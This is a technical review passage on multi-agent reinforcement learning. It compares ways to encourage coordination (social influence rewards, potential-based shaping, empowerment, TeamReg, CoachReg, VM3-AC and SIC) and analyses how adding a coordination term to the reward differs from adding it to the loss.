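The table shows collective reward at the end of training. It includes an earlier method, inequity aversion, which penalises agents whose rewards differ too much from the rest of the group's. Unlike the influence reward, inequity aversion requires agents to see one another's rewards.

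| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C with task reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence from a learned model | 392 | 588 |

All three versions of the influence reward beat ordinary A3C, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The learned model did best in Cleanup but improved on A3C by only 21 per cent in Harvest.

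The best weight on influence also varied widely, from 0.146 to 2.521 for the policies that chose actions, partly because the versions used different formulas to compare probabilities. A designer therefore can't assume that a weight that works in one game will work in another. Influence agents were still ahead when Jaques and colleagues compared the five best settings for each method, so the results did not depend on a single lucky setting.

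Collective reward is an imperfect measure of cooperation. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to collect apples. This left fewer agents to overharvest, so collective reward was very high even though one agent got nothing. Jaques and colleagues excluded these runs.

They also multiplied collective reward by a measure of equality, 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient. G is 0 when all agents earn the same and rises as their rewards diverge. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, taking equal turns would keep the full 5 points per step, while the 3:1 pattern, with G = 0.25, would drop to 3.75. Influence agents also did better on this measure. But Jaques and colleagues did not report separate earnings for influencers and the agents they influenced in the first experiment, so their results do not show whether one group gained at the other's expense.

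Rewarding agents for the group's total also did not ensure that everyone gained. Jaques and colleagues trained agents on their own reward plus a weighted share of everyone else's. Collective reward rose in both games, but in every Cleanup solution with a total above 20, at least one agent scored zero or less.

### The locked box

Jaques and colleagues also built a small game to check that the influence reward worked as expected. One agent starts inside a box. The other can open the box or eat apples, which never run out. An A3C agent with only task reward never opened the box once it finished learning. An agent with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of runs, usually within the first few steps, and its influence reward rose sharply when it did.

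The result shows that the reward can make an agent help a partner with little loss to itself. But in this game, the obvious way to influence the partner is also a way to help it, so the test can't distinguish an incentive to influence from an incentive to help.

### Replications and later work

Independent support is limited. The master's thesis *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020) tested added rewards based on curiosity and empowerment in Cleanup and Harvest, using agents trained with PPO, another policy-gradient algorithm. It found no conclusive evidence that the added rewards made a difference, and PPO failed in Harvest with or without them. But Heemskerk did not tune the training settings, which could explain the result.

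In the documentation for the games' public code, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues (2019) report results only for untuned PPO and note that A3C, the algorithm in the original experiments, "remains untested", so the code does not settle the question.

Some later papers cite or build on the influence reward without repeating the original test. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) lists it among the added rewards that have led to cooperation in Cleanup. In *PIMAEX* (2025), Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues combine ideas from influence and curiosity in a reward meant to help several agents explore.

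*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) uses versions of both games, but compares its method with plain PPO and agents that have access to others' true rewards, not with influence agents. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what another agent observes. Like the influence reward, this works without access to others' rewards, but it estimates how well the other agent is doing rather than how strongly that agent responds.

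### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

An added reward can speed up learning, but it can also change which policy is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified a kind of added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged for a single learner, and traced some well-known failures to other kinds of added reward.

Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so every round trip earns 1 point. Without discounting, riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

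A similar failure occurred in a 1998 experiment that Klassen cites. The designers rewarded a simulated bicycle for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

The solution is to take back the bonus when the agent moves away. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward for a move from s to s′:

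$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In the bicycle example, if the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal and there is no discounting, a move forward adds 3 points and a move back subtracts 3. A round trip therefore still reduces the total reward by 2 points, as it did before the designer added the potential.

The same cancellation happens over a whole run. With γ below 1 and potentials that stay within fixed limits, the added rewards sum to

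$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The total depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. Researchers call this potential-based shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, unless the designer knows more about the task, adding any other kind of reward that depends on the agent's moves may cause a worse policy to earn the highest return.

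### What carries over to several agents

With several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. Researchers therefore often look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can increase its return by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged. This is because, as with a single learner, the added rewards shift an agent's return by a fixed amount, whatever its partners do.

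Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed that shaping a Q-learner's reward has the same effect as starting it with different estimates of future reward. Different estimates lead the agent to try different actions, which changes what every other agent experiences.

They demonstrated this in a small game with two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe option worth 9 points and a risky one. If it takes the risk, each agent picks one of two actions. They score 10 if the actions match and −10 if they don't. The game has three equilibria: taking the safe option, matching on the first action and matching on the second.

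Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of Q-learners 100 times under each of several conditions. The agents learned to match in 72 per cent of runs without shaping, and in every run with potentials that favoured matching. With potentials that favoured mismatching, they never learned to match. They settled for the safe option rather than mismatching, because mismatching was still not an equilibrium.

In a further test, the researchers added a bonus that was not potential-based, including 30 points for a mismatch. This made a mismatch worth 20 points at that stage, compared with 10 for a match, and the agents learned to mismatch.

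### Why a coordination bonus can change what agents do

The social influence reward is not potential-based, because it depends on the agent's action and on how partners respond, not just on the difference in potential between two states. In its standard form, it is also never negative, so agents that repeat a loop of states can keep accumulating it. Without discounting, potential-based rewards would sum to zero over each loop.

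These bonuses can add up to a large total. At γ = 0.99, one unit of influence at every step forever has a total discounted value of 100, which at λ = 1 is worth as much as eating 100 apples at once. In the chain game, a similar steady bonus for mutual information gave a team that never moved a higher score than a team that finished.

Jaques and colleagues also kept the influence reward at full weight after raising it, so the final policies came from training on both rewards. Reducing it to zero late in training would have returned the agents to learning from task reward alone. The researchers acknowledge that whether influence leads to cooperation may depend on the game and on the balance between the two rewards.

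A designer could try to turn a coordination measure into a potential, for example by setting Φ(s) to the usual level of coordination in state s. Agents would then earn a bonus for entering states where they usually coordinate and lose it on leaving. But that level changes as partners learn, and the earlier proofs cover only fixed potentials. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extends the method to potentials that change during learning.

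Potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged, which also limits what it can achieve. If two agents play the prisoner's dilemma only once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so no potential-based reward can make cooperation an equilibrium. The designer needs a bonus that changes the equilibria, and such a bonus can also create bad ones. Shaping can achieve more in repeated games, because they can already have cooperative equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko cite an experiment with the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent with shaping led an agent without it to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

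### Empowerment in groups

Jaques and colleagues describe their reward as a social form of empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what happens later. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) also studies empowerment among several agents, but it measures an agent's control over its own future rather than its effect on others' actions. At each step, the agents calculate which action would most increase empowerment and take it, without a task reward or trial-and-error learning.

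Formally, an agent's empowerment is the maximum mutual information between its next sequence of actions, U, and the part of its future state that it is trying to control, Y:

$$\mathcal{E}(x_0)=\max_{\pi} I(Y;U\mid x_0)$$

Here x₀ is the current state, and π is the probability distribution from which the agent draws the actions it considers. Shah and colleagues simplify the calculation by approximating the effects of small actions as linear. With a single action and a single quantity to control, the result in bits is

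$$\mathcal{E}=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N+D}\right)$$

where S is the strength of the agent's own effect, N is random noise and D is the disturbance from other agents. With S = 3, N = 1 and no disturbance, empowerment is 1 bit. If a partner adds a disturbance of 2, it falls to half a bit. An agent can therefore gain empowerment by reaching a state where others disturb it less, whether or not that is good for them.

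Shah and colleagues first tested two pendulums with an elastic cord between their tips. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum, and each maximised its own empowerment. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, restricting the weaker agent through the cord. When the two were similar in strength, both could reach the upright position and then had high empowerment, though generally less than an agent that dominated its partner.

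The researchers then had one agent maximise its partner's empowerment instead of its own. The partner could now reach the upright position in some cases where it had been too weak before. The influence reward has no setting for choosing whose control to increase. But empowerment does not measure task reward either, so an agent can have many options and still earn little.

Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Without empowerment, the flock soon moved in a single direction and each agent lost most of its control over its own heading. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100, every agent except one leader maximised the leader's empowerment. These agents gave up their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's, lining up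 with one another while the leader moved the opposite way.

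## Putting coordination directly into the loss

In the loss route, the training program calculates how a small change in each parameter of a policy network would change C, and adjusts the parameters to raise it. Agents receive no reward for coordinating. They don't have to learn by trial and error which actions count as coordinated, and the program can push them towards coordination before they earn any task reward.

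Roy and colleagues built two methods of this kind, TeamReg and CoachReg, for games with rare rewards. Both extend MADDPG, the algorithm that trained the best predators in the 2018 pursuit study. An MADDPG policy outputs an action directly, such as a force, so we can calculate how each parameter affects the action.

### TeamReg

TeamReg uses the predictability measure described earlier. C^{i,j} is the score for agent i's forecasts of agent j's actions, and agent i maximises

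$$J_i^{\text{total}}=J_i+\lambda_1\sum_{j\neq i}C^{i,j}+\lambda_2\sum_{j\neq i}C^{j,i}$$

The weight λ₁ sets how strongly agent i is trained to predict its teammates, and λ₂ sets how strongly it is trained to be predictable to them.

The program can shrink a forecasting error by changing either the forecast or the action. Suppose agent i forecasts that agent j will push with a force of 0.2, and agent j pushes with 0.8. The λ₁ term raises the forecast towards 0.8, while the λ₂ term lowers the action towards 0.2. If the two weights are equal and nothing else acts on the networks, the forecast and action meet at about 0.5, whether or not that is a useful force.

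The pseudocode shows how this works in training. For each agent i, the program does the following:

1. It takes a batch of past steps and calculates agent i's errors in forecasting each teammate.
2. For each teammate j, it changes agent j's policy so that j's actions move closer to i's forecasts.
3. It updates agent i's value function from the task reward.
4. It changes agent i's policy to raise i's expected return and improve i's forecasts.

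The second step is the unusual one. With α as the learning rate and θ_j as the parameters of agent j's policy, the update is

$$\theta_j\leftarrow\theta_j+\alpha\,\lambda_2\,\nabla_{\theta_j}C^{i,j}$$

Agent i's forecasting error thus changes agent j's behaviour through an update that does not include agent j's return. Agent j's task reward affects its policy only in the fourth step, when its own turn comes.

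The extra outputs that make the forecasts are needed only during training, so a designer can remove them afterwards. With three agents, they add about 1.25 per cent to the number of parameters.

### CoachReg

CoachReg is designed to make agents change plan at the same moment, as footballers do when their team loses the ball. Each policy network contains four sub-policies. Choosing one keeps 32 of the 128 units in the network's first hidden layer active and switches off the rest. At each step, the agent uses its own observation to choose a sub-policy.

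Agents with this design could still switch at different times. During training, CoachReg therefore adds a coach, a separate network that sees every agent's observation and chooses one sub-policy for the whole team. Agent i maximises

$$J_i^{\text{total}}=J_i+w_1C_i+w_2J_i^{\text{coach}},\qquad C_i=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{\text{coach}}\,\|\,p^{i})\big]$$

Here p^coach and p^i are the probabilities with which the coach and agent i choose each sub-policy. C_i reaches its maximum of zero when these probabilities match. J_i^coach is agent i's expected return if it uses the coach's choice, and w₁ and w₂ are weights.

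The coach learns to make choices that bring high returns and that the agents can work out for themselves. It gains little from a plan that depends on information only it can see, because the agents could not follow it. After training, the designer removes the coach, and the agents choose their sub-policies alone.

### Results with shared rewards

Roy and colleagues tested both methods on four simulated tasks in two dimensions. Agents share their rewards in three of them:

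- **Spread.** Three agents must cover three landmarks. At each step, the team earns a point for every covered landmark and loses one for every collision.
- **Bounce.** Two agents joined by a spring must position themselves so that a falling ball bounces off the spring towards a target. A hit earns 10 points, and other bounces earn at most 0.2.
- **Chase.** Two predators must trap a faster prey against a wall or in a corner. They earn a point at each step for every predator touching it.

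The fourth task, Compromise, gives two agents separate rewards, and there TeamReg did worse than plain MADDPG.

For each method and task, the researchers tried 50 random combinations of training settings, with 3 seeds each. They then retrained with the best combination on 10 seeds for twice as long. The table shows mean return and standard error. It includes DDPG, in which each agent's value function takes only that agent's own observation and action as input, and reduced versions of both new methods.

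| Method | Spread | Bounce | Chase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 133 ± 12 | 3.6 ± 1.4 | 727 ± 87 |
| MADDPG | 159 ± 6 | 4.0 ± 1.6 | 834 ± 80 |
| MADDPG, one network for all agents | 47 ± 8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 980 ± 64 |
| TeamReg without λ₂ | 183 ± 10 | 3.8 ± 1.5 | 946 ± 69 |
| TeamReg | 216 ± 12 | 5.8 ± 1.3 | 917 ± 90 |
| Sub-policies without a coach | 221 ± 11 | 3.7 ± 1.1 | 722 ± 82 |
| CoachReg | 210 ± 12 | 7.4 ± 1.2 | 949 ± 54 |

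Both methods had a higher average than MADDPG on all three tasks, but only the gains on Spread were large compared with the standard errors. On Chase, agents that simply shared one network did best. Roy and colleagues explain that the predators' best strategy in that task is to move symmetrically.

Setting λ₂ to zero tests whether agents benefit from being predictable or only from learning to predict. On Spread, full TeamReg scored 216 and the reduced version 183, which suggests that predictability helped. The evidence from the other tasks is weak. Full TeamReg's lead on Bounce is within the noise, and it scored slightly lower than the reduced version on Chase. The paper's text nevertheless describes it as better on every task except Compromise. The best λ₂ found in the search was 0.29 on Spread but only 0.0026 on Bounce and Chase, near the bottom of the range tested. Such a small weight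 might still matter early in training, when the task reward gives agents almost nothing to learn from, but it puts little pressure on them to be predictable.

The forecasting errors on Spread also suggest that the term matters most early in training. They were lowest with both weights in use, but they rose after about 8,000 episodes, as the agents began to master the task. By then the task reward gave a strong enough signal to outweigh the pressure to be predictable.

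With sub-policies but no coach, CoachReg's agents scored 221 on Spread, so the coach did not cause the improvement there. On Bounce and Chase, agents with a coach did much better than agents with only sub-policies. In some Bounce runs, both agents used one sub-policy for some target positions and another for the rest, and they still chose the same one as each other after the coach was removed. On Chase, they relied more on a single sub-policy and were less synchronised, so synchronised switching may not explain the score there.

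Roy and colleagues also trained agents in a football simulator, where attackers tried to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. They tested 25 combinations of settings for each method and retrained the best one with 10 random seeds. MADDPG averaged 0.004 points per episode, TeamReg 0.006 and CoachReg 0.088. If a goal is worth one point, CoachReg scored in about one episode in eleven, while the other two methods almost never scored.

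### Why separate policies have no mutual information

Mutual information measures dependence between actions more directly than predictability does, but it cannot train agents that see the same state and choose separately. Their actions are independent given that state, so their mutual information conditioned on it is zero whatever their policies, and a loss term based on it has zero gradient.

The same independence limits how agents can coordinate. *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two cars at a junction. Ideally, car A goes while B stops half the time, and B goes while A stops the other half. No pair of independent policies can produce this pattern. If each car goes with probability 1/2, they both go a quarter of the time and both wait a quarter of the time.

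A signal that both drivers can see, such as a traffic light, solves the problem. If A goes on one colour and B on the other, they never collide or both wait, and with a fair light the mutual information between their actions is one bit. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) proves that a shared binary signal can reproduce a pattern of opposite actions exactly, without messages between the agents. An unfair light, such as one that favours A three times out of four, also links the drivers' actions, but it makes B do most of the waiting.

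The cars could also avoid every collision without a shared signal if A always went first. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026) studies a fully cooperative setting where each agent can use the whole team's history. It proves that linking the agents' random choices never raises the best achievable reward in this setting, and that some policy with no randomness is always equally good. A shared signal can therefore help these agents find a good policy, but it can't improve on the best one.

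When agents pursue their own rewards, however, a shared random seed can raise their combined payoff without changing those rewards. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a game in which the seed raises the combined payoff from 9.333 to 10.5, and neither agent can gain by ignoring its part of the signal.

### VM3-AC

*A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called VM3-AC, in which every policy receives the same random vector z at each step. The vector contains no information about the game.

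Mutual information is hard to calculate exactly, so VM3-AC maximises the lower bound given earlier, made up of entropy and predictability. For N agents, agent i's objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r_t+\beta H(a_t^i\mid s_t)+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j\neq i}\big[\log q(a_t^i\mid a_t^j,s_t)+\log q(a_t^j\mid a_t^i,s_t)\big]\Big)$$

Here r_t is the team's reward, β is the coordination weight and q is a learned forecast of one agent's action from another's. In an earlier version of the work, Kim and colleagues describe the first forecasting term as making agent i's action easier for agent j to predict, and the second as making j's action easier for i to predict. These terms correspond roughly to λ₂ and λ₁ in TeamReg, respectively.

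VM3-AC lies between the reward route and the loss route. Its coordination terms are inside the discounted sum, so the value functions include future coordination along with future reward. An agent can therefore learn to seek situations where the team will be well coordinated, as in the reward route. But the policy update also differentiates the forecasting terms directly, as in the loss route.

Early forecasts are unreliable, so Kim and colleagues restrict the direct update to one of the two forecasts. The update changes agent i's policy only to make its action more informative about its partner's action. The λ₂ term in TeamReg instead changes an agent's action to match what its partner expected.

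The researchers tested VM3-AC on four kinds of cooperative task with continuous actions, averaging results over 7 seeds. It ended training ahead of MADDPG, a version of the influence reward and two other methods. Its lead was especially large in a walking task that required agents to coordinate at the same moment, and in a pursuit game where four predators had to hunt in pairs. VM3-AC also outperformed five other methods on three maps from the video game StarCraft II that the researchers had modified to make rewards rarer.

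The method may have helped in the pursuit game because agents with the mutual-information term tended to explore in pairs early in training. Agents rewarded only for varied behaviour tended to wander off alone, which made it harder to discover that two predators together could catch prey. In the walking task, removing z lowered performance, and β values between about 0.05 and 0.1 worked well.

A further test replaced z with its average value, a constant, once training was over. The trained policies then had no shared randomness and, since the test also removed each policy's own randomness, the mutual information between their actions in a given state was zero. Their returns hardly changed:

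| Signal during testing | Two predators | Three predators | Four predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared random vector | 413 | 734 | 1,123 |
| Constant | 409 | 743 | 1,147 |

The agents therefore did not need a high C to perform well once they had learned the task. This fits the proof that linked randomness cannot improve a cooperative team's best policy, and it suggests that the signal helped mainly by improving exploration.

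### Signal Instructed Coordination

Chen and colleagues also give every agent the same random vector, but draw it once at the start of each episode. Agents could easily ignore it as noise. Signal Instructed Coordination (SIC) discourages this by training an extra network, U, to reconstruct the signal z from the state and the team's actions. The added loss is

$$L_I=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log U(z\mid s,a)\big]$$

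The loss is low when the agents' actions reveal which signal they received. Minimising it changes the policies and U but does not change the value function's objective, so SIC counts as a method that puts coordination directly into the loss.

The measure here is mutual information between the signal and the joint action, which can be high even if the agents are not coordinating. Suppose car A goes or stops according to the light, while car B always stops. A's action reveals the signal perfectly, yet the two cars' actions are independent. Policies that choose actions at random create another loophole. Random choices are hard to differentiate through, so U takes the last hidden layer of each policy as input instead. A network could record the signal in that layer without acting on it.

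SIC's clearest success came in a game where a team had to be unpredictable to its opponents. In Rock-Paper-Scissors-Well, each team has two agents, and each agent chooses "access" or "yield". Two yields make rock, and two accesses make the well, the weakest option. The two mixed pairs make paper and scissors. The best strategy is to play rock, paper and scissors each a third of the time and never use the well.

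Independent agents cannot play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. To play paper and scissors equally often, both agents must choose "access" with the same probability p. Each pair in which only one agent chooses "access" then occurs with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than a quarter. Teams with SIC learned to divide the possible signals into three regions of roughly equal probability, one for each good option. In a four-round version, they beat teams of independent agents.

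The gains in a pursuit game were smaller. With two predators chasing two MADDPG-trained prey, MADDPG predators scored 3.07 ± 0.65. Adding SIC raised this to 3.32 ± 0.47, and adding the signal without the loss gave 3.14 ± 0.56. With four on each side, MADDPG scored 41.3, SIC 42.2 and the signal alone 39.6. The error ranges overlapped at both team sizes. When Chen and colleagues added SIC to COMA, another multi-agent algorithm, its two-predator teams scored lower against two of the four kinds of prey.

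The researchers also replayed 10,000 games from a single starting layout. SIC predators made 3,806 catches, compared with 3,068 for MADDPG predators. When SIC controlled the prey instead, catches fell to 2,041. These differences are larger, but results from one layout are weak evidence of how the method would perform from others.

A related experiment supports the worry that networks will ignore a shared signal. In *Making two action heads agree*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied two output branches of a single robot's policy, which had to choose the same route past an obstacle. When both branches received a random signal that was not used to build their training targets, the signal had almost no effect on whether they agreed. This is only an analogy for two agents, since neither branch has its own reward.

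Sun and colleagues also tried a loss that penalised differences between the branches' outputs, much as TeamReg penalises differences between forecasts and actions. The branches agreed more often, but a smaller share of their routes were valid. Two branches that always go left never disagree, so the researchers score agreement as the rate of disagreement expected by chance minus the observed rate. Both rates are zero for those two branches, so their score is zero.

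### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods often apply mutual information to signals about the task. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between an agent's messages and its actions, so that a message helps teammates predict what the sender will do. *ICCO* (2025) uses a similar term to tie a group of robots' behaviour to a coordinator's instructions.

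Other methods train agents to predict their teammates without also training the teammates to be predictable. In *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), each agent learns to predict its teammates' movements and rewards from its own internal state. The method outperformed three communication-based methods in pursuit games and simulated football. Predicting a partner's reward gives an agent information about who gains, which most coordination measures leave out, but the added loss gives the agent no incentive to make sure its partner gains too.

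Despature, Shibata and Matsubara (2026), in *CoLF*, apply one-way prediction to two four-legged robots that push a box to a landmark. The leader knows where the landmark is and the follower does not. The follower's network has an extra output that predicts the leader's action, and its training loss includes

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{CE}}=-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a^{L}\mid o^{F})\big]$$

where a^L is the leader's action, o^F is the follower's observation and λ is 0.03. The leader's loss contains no such term. In TeamReg's notation, the follower has a positive λ₁ and the leader's λ₂ is zero, so the follower adapts to the leader and the leader is free to concentrate on the task.

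In simulation, Despature and colleagues trained three policies for each method and ran 100 trials with each policy. With one landmark, the robots brought the box to within 0.65 metres of it in 44 per cent of trials with the prediction loss and 33 per cent without it. With two similar landmarks, they succeeded in 59 per cent of trials with the loss and 22 per cent without it. Results varied widely between training runs, so the second difference is much clearer than the first.

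CoLF succeeded in 24 of 25 trials with real robots, and the strongest rival method succeeded in 11. But the rival method gave both robots the landmark's position and had no leader or follower, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the prediction loss.

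## Why the reward and the loss train different behaviour

Barton and colleagues offered the reward route and the loss route as alternatives, but the same C and λ can produce different behaviour under each, because each route uses only part of the gradient of the combined objective.

### The two parts of the gradient

Take an agent whose policy has parameters θ, and ignore discounting. Over an episode, its objective is

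$$J^{\text{total}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(r_t+\lambda\,C_\theta(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where r_t is the task reward at step t and C_θ(s) is the level of coordination in state s under the current policies. C depends on θ because an agent that changes how it acts in a state also changes how coordinated it is there.

A change in θ therefore affects total coordination in two ways. It changes which states the agents reach, and it changes how coordinated they are once they get there. The product rule of calculus gives one term for each:

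$$\nabla J^{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{k\ge t}\big(r_k+\lambda\,C_\theta(s_k)\big)\Big]}_{\text{credit term}}+\underbrace{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla C_\theta(s_t)\Big]}_{\text{direct term}}$$

The credit term makes an action more likely if a lot of task reward and coordination follow it. The direct term treats the visited states as fixed and raises C in them.

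In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) derived this split between a direct term and a credit term for a pair of agents. Alice knows which of two goals is rewarded, and Bob has to infer it by watching her. How much she reveals is measured by the mutual information between her goal and her action in a given state. The direct term changes how much she reveals in her present state, while the credit term leads her to future states where she will reveal more.

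The reward route never differentiates C, so it uses only the credit term. The usual loss route differentiates C on a batch of states the agents have already visited, which gives the direct term. The task reward still trains the policy in the ordinary way. Some methods, including VM3-AC and the method of Strouse and colleagues, use both terms.

### Whether agents travel to coordinate

Suppose an agent can spend each step either near its partner, where C is 1 and the task reward is 0, or far away, where C is 0 and the task reward is 1. If the agent chooses to be near with probability p, its expected total per step is (1 − p) + λp.

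The slope of this total with respect to p is λ − 1, and in the reward route the agent follows that slope. If λ exceeds 1, p rises towards 1 and the agent stays beside its partner, earning nothing from the task.

When C is added to the loss, the program differentiates it separately in each place. C is 1 in one place and 0 in the other regardless of p, so both derivatives are zero. Only the task reward affects p, and its slope is −1, so the agent stays far away even if λ is 1,000.

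Now suppose that C near the partner is 1 only if the agent responds to what the partner does. The loss route would train the agent to respond when it is near the partner, but not to go there. The agent might still learn to go there if responding earned more task reward. An update made near the partner can also affect choices elsewhere, because a neural network uses the same parameters in every state, but this side effect could make the agent either more or less likely to approach the partner.

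Using C as a reward has the opposite weakness if the program computes C from the whole policy. Every action in a state earns the same C, so the agent learns which states to seek but not how to coordinate better within them. The influence reward avoids this by scoring the particular action the agent took.

In a second game from Strouse and colleagues, an agent learned to take a detour because of an information term. Alice could open either door with a master key, but fetching it took longer than fetching the key to the correct door. With a negative weight on the term, which rewarded her for hiding her goal, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of training runs. Without the term, or with a positive weight, she took the shortest path. The training used both parts of the gradient, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

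### A parallel from entropy

Designers have long added entropy to the reward and to the loss to encourage agents to explore. The soft actor-critic algorithm uses it in both the reward and the policy's loss. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) compared the standard algorithm with a version that kept entropy only in the loss.

One test used a chain of five positions. The agent lost 0.05 points per step until it reached the far end, which ended the episode. At the start of training, its random actions earned an entropy bonus of about 0.14 points per step, so it gained about 0.09 points per step overall and stopped gaining when it finished. With a fixed weight on entropy, the standard algorithm made hardly any progress. The loss-only version learned to finish.

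The same thing happened in a walking task. At one stage of training, a two-legged robot did the splits and stayed on the ground, which prolonged the episode and the bonus. The loss-only version did as well as or better than the standard algorithm across a large set of control tasks.

Yu and colleagues also tried subtracting the bonus's running average, so that an ordinary step earned about zero. This solved the chain task too. A designer could do the same with a coordination reward to stop agents from prolonging episodes, but the agents would still prefer places where C is above average. In the two-state example, subtracting a constant from C in both places leaves the slope at λ − 1.

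The entropy results are only partial evidence about the two routes, because they compare the loss alone with the loss plus the reward. The problem also depended on the task, since all the versions learned the chain task when it continued after the agent reached the end. Yu and colleagues cite two smaller comparisons by other researchers, which found little difference or a slight advantage for including the reward.

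### Whose parameters change

A reward changes only the policy of the agent that receives it. If agent i earns a bonus for influencing agent j, i looks for actions that j already reacts to. Agent j becomes more or less responsive only if its own rewards lead it to.

A loss can change any network that the program can differentiate. TeamReg, for instance, adjusts a teammate's policy to fit another agent's forecasts. Unlike changing the reward, this requires access to the teammate's parameters, which a designer does not have if the partner is a person or another company's system.

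In mixed-motive games, it matters more whose parameters are changed. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) designed one loss that makes speakers send different messages in different situations and another that makes listeners react to messages. They warn that either behaviour could make an agent easier to exploit if its partner has different interests, but they tested the losses only in fully cooperative games.

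### How noisy the signal is

The credit term scores each action by the sum of C over all later steps, most of which the action did not cause. Suppose 100 steps remain in an episode and C varies independently at each one, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The sum has a standard deviation of 5. If an action raises C by 1 at a single later step, estimating that effect with a standard error of 0.25 takes about 400 episodes. A good value function removes some of this noise, but it must be updated continually because C changes as the policies do.

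*Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives some evidence of this difficulty. The study guided each agent's exploration by that agent's own contribution. Performance fell when the researchers used the whole team's contribution instead, and fell further when they turned that signal into a shared reward. They suggest that the agents struggled to learn which of them had earned a reward that kept changing, though they did not test this explanation separately.

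Putting the term in the loss avoids adding up later coordination and gives each parameter its own derivative at every visited state, but these derivatives can cause problems in training. Eccles and colleagues first tried to maximise the mutual information between a speaker's message and what it had experienced, and got poor solutions. They suspect this was partly because the gradient becomes infinite as the policy approaches the maximum, where each situation has exactly one message. They switched to an objective that kept some randomness in each situation, usually about half the maximum entropy.

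### The zero-gradient trap

Programs often estimate mutual information by averaging the log-ratio in its formula over sampled pairs of actions. Differentiating each log-ratio and averaging the results gives zero rather than the gradient of the mutual information.

The earlier example of an agent whose partner always does the opposite shows why. The agent goes left with probability p = 3/4. The log-ratio is −log₂ p, or 0.42 bits, when it goes left, and −log₂(1 − p), or 2 bits, when it goes right. If p rises slightly, the first log-ratio changes at a rate of −1.92 and the second at a rate of +5.77. Weighted by how often each occurs, these rates cancel:

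$$0.75\times(-1.92)+0.25\times 5.77\approx 0$$

The true slope is −1.58. It is negative because the mutual information would rise if the agent chose more evenly. The calculation gets this wrong because it leaves out the effect of p on how often each action occurs. As p rises, the agent goes left more often, which adds 0.42, and right less often, which subtracts 2.

The cancellation is general. For any distribution p_θ,

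$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(x)\big]=\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\frac{\nabla p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)}=\nabla\sum_x p_\theta(x)=\nabla 1=0$$

and the log-ratio is made up entirely of such logarithms.

One solution is to sum over all the actions, weighting each by its probability, and differentiate the whole sum. For the two simulated footballers, the sum has only 441 terms per state. TeamReg avoids this problem because it either compares whole distributions or differentiates through an action that the network outputs directly, such as a force.

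Another solution is to put the sampled log-ratio in the reward. The credit term multiplies each log-ratio by the change in θ that makes the action more likely, which gives the correct slope of −1.58 in the example. Each action is credited with its own log-ratio as well as those that follow, so here putting the log-ratio in the reward also improves coordination within a state.

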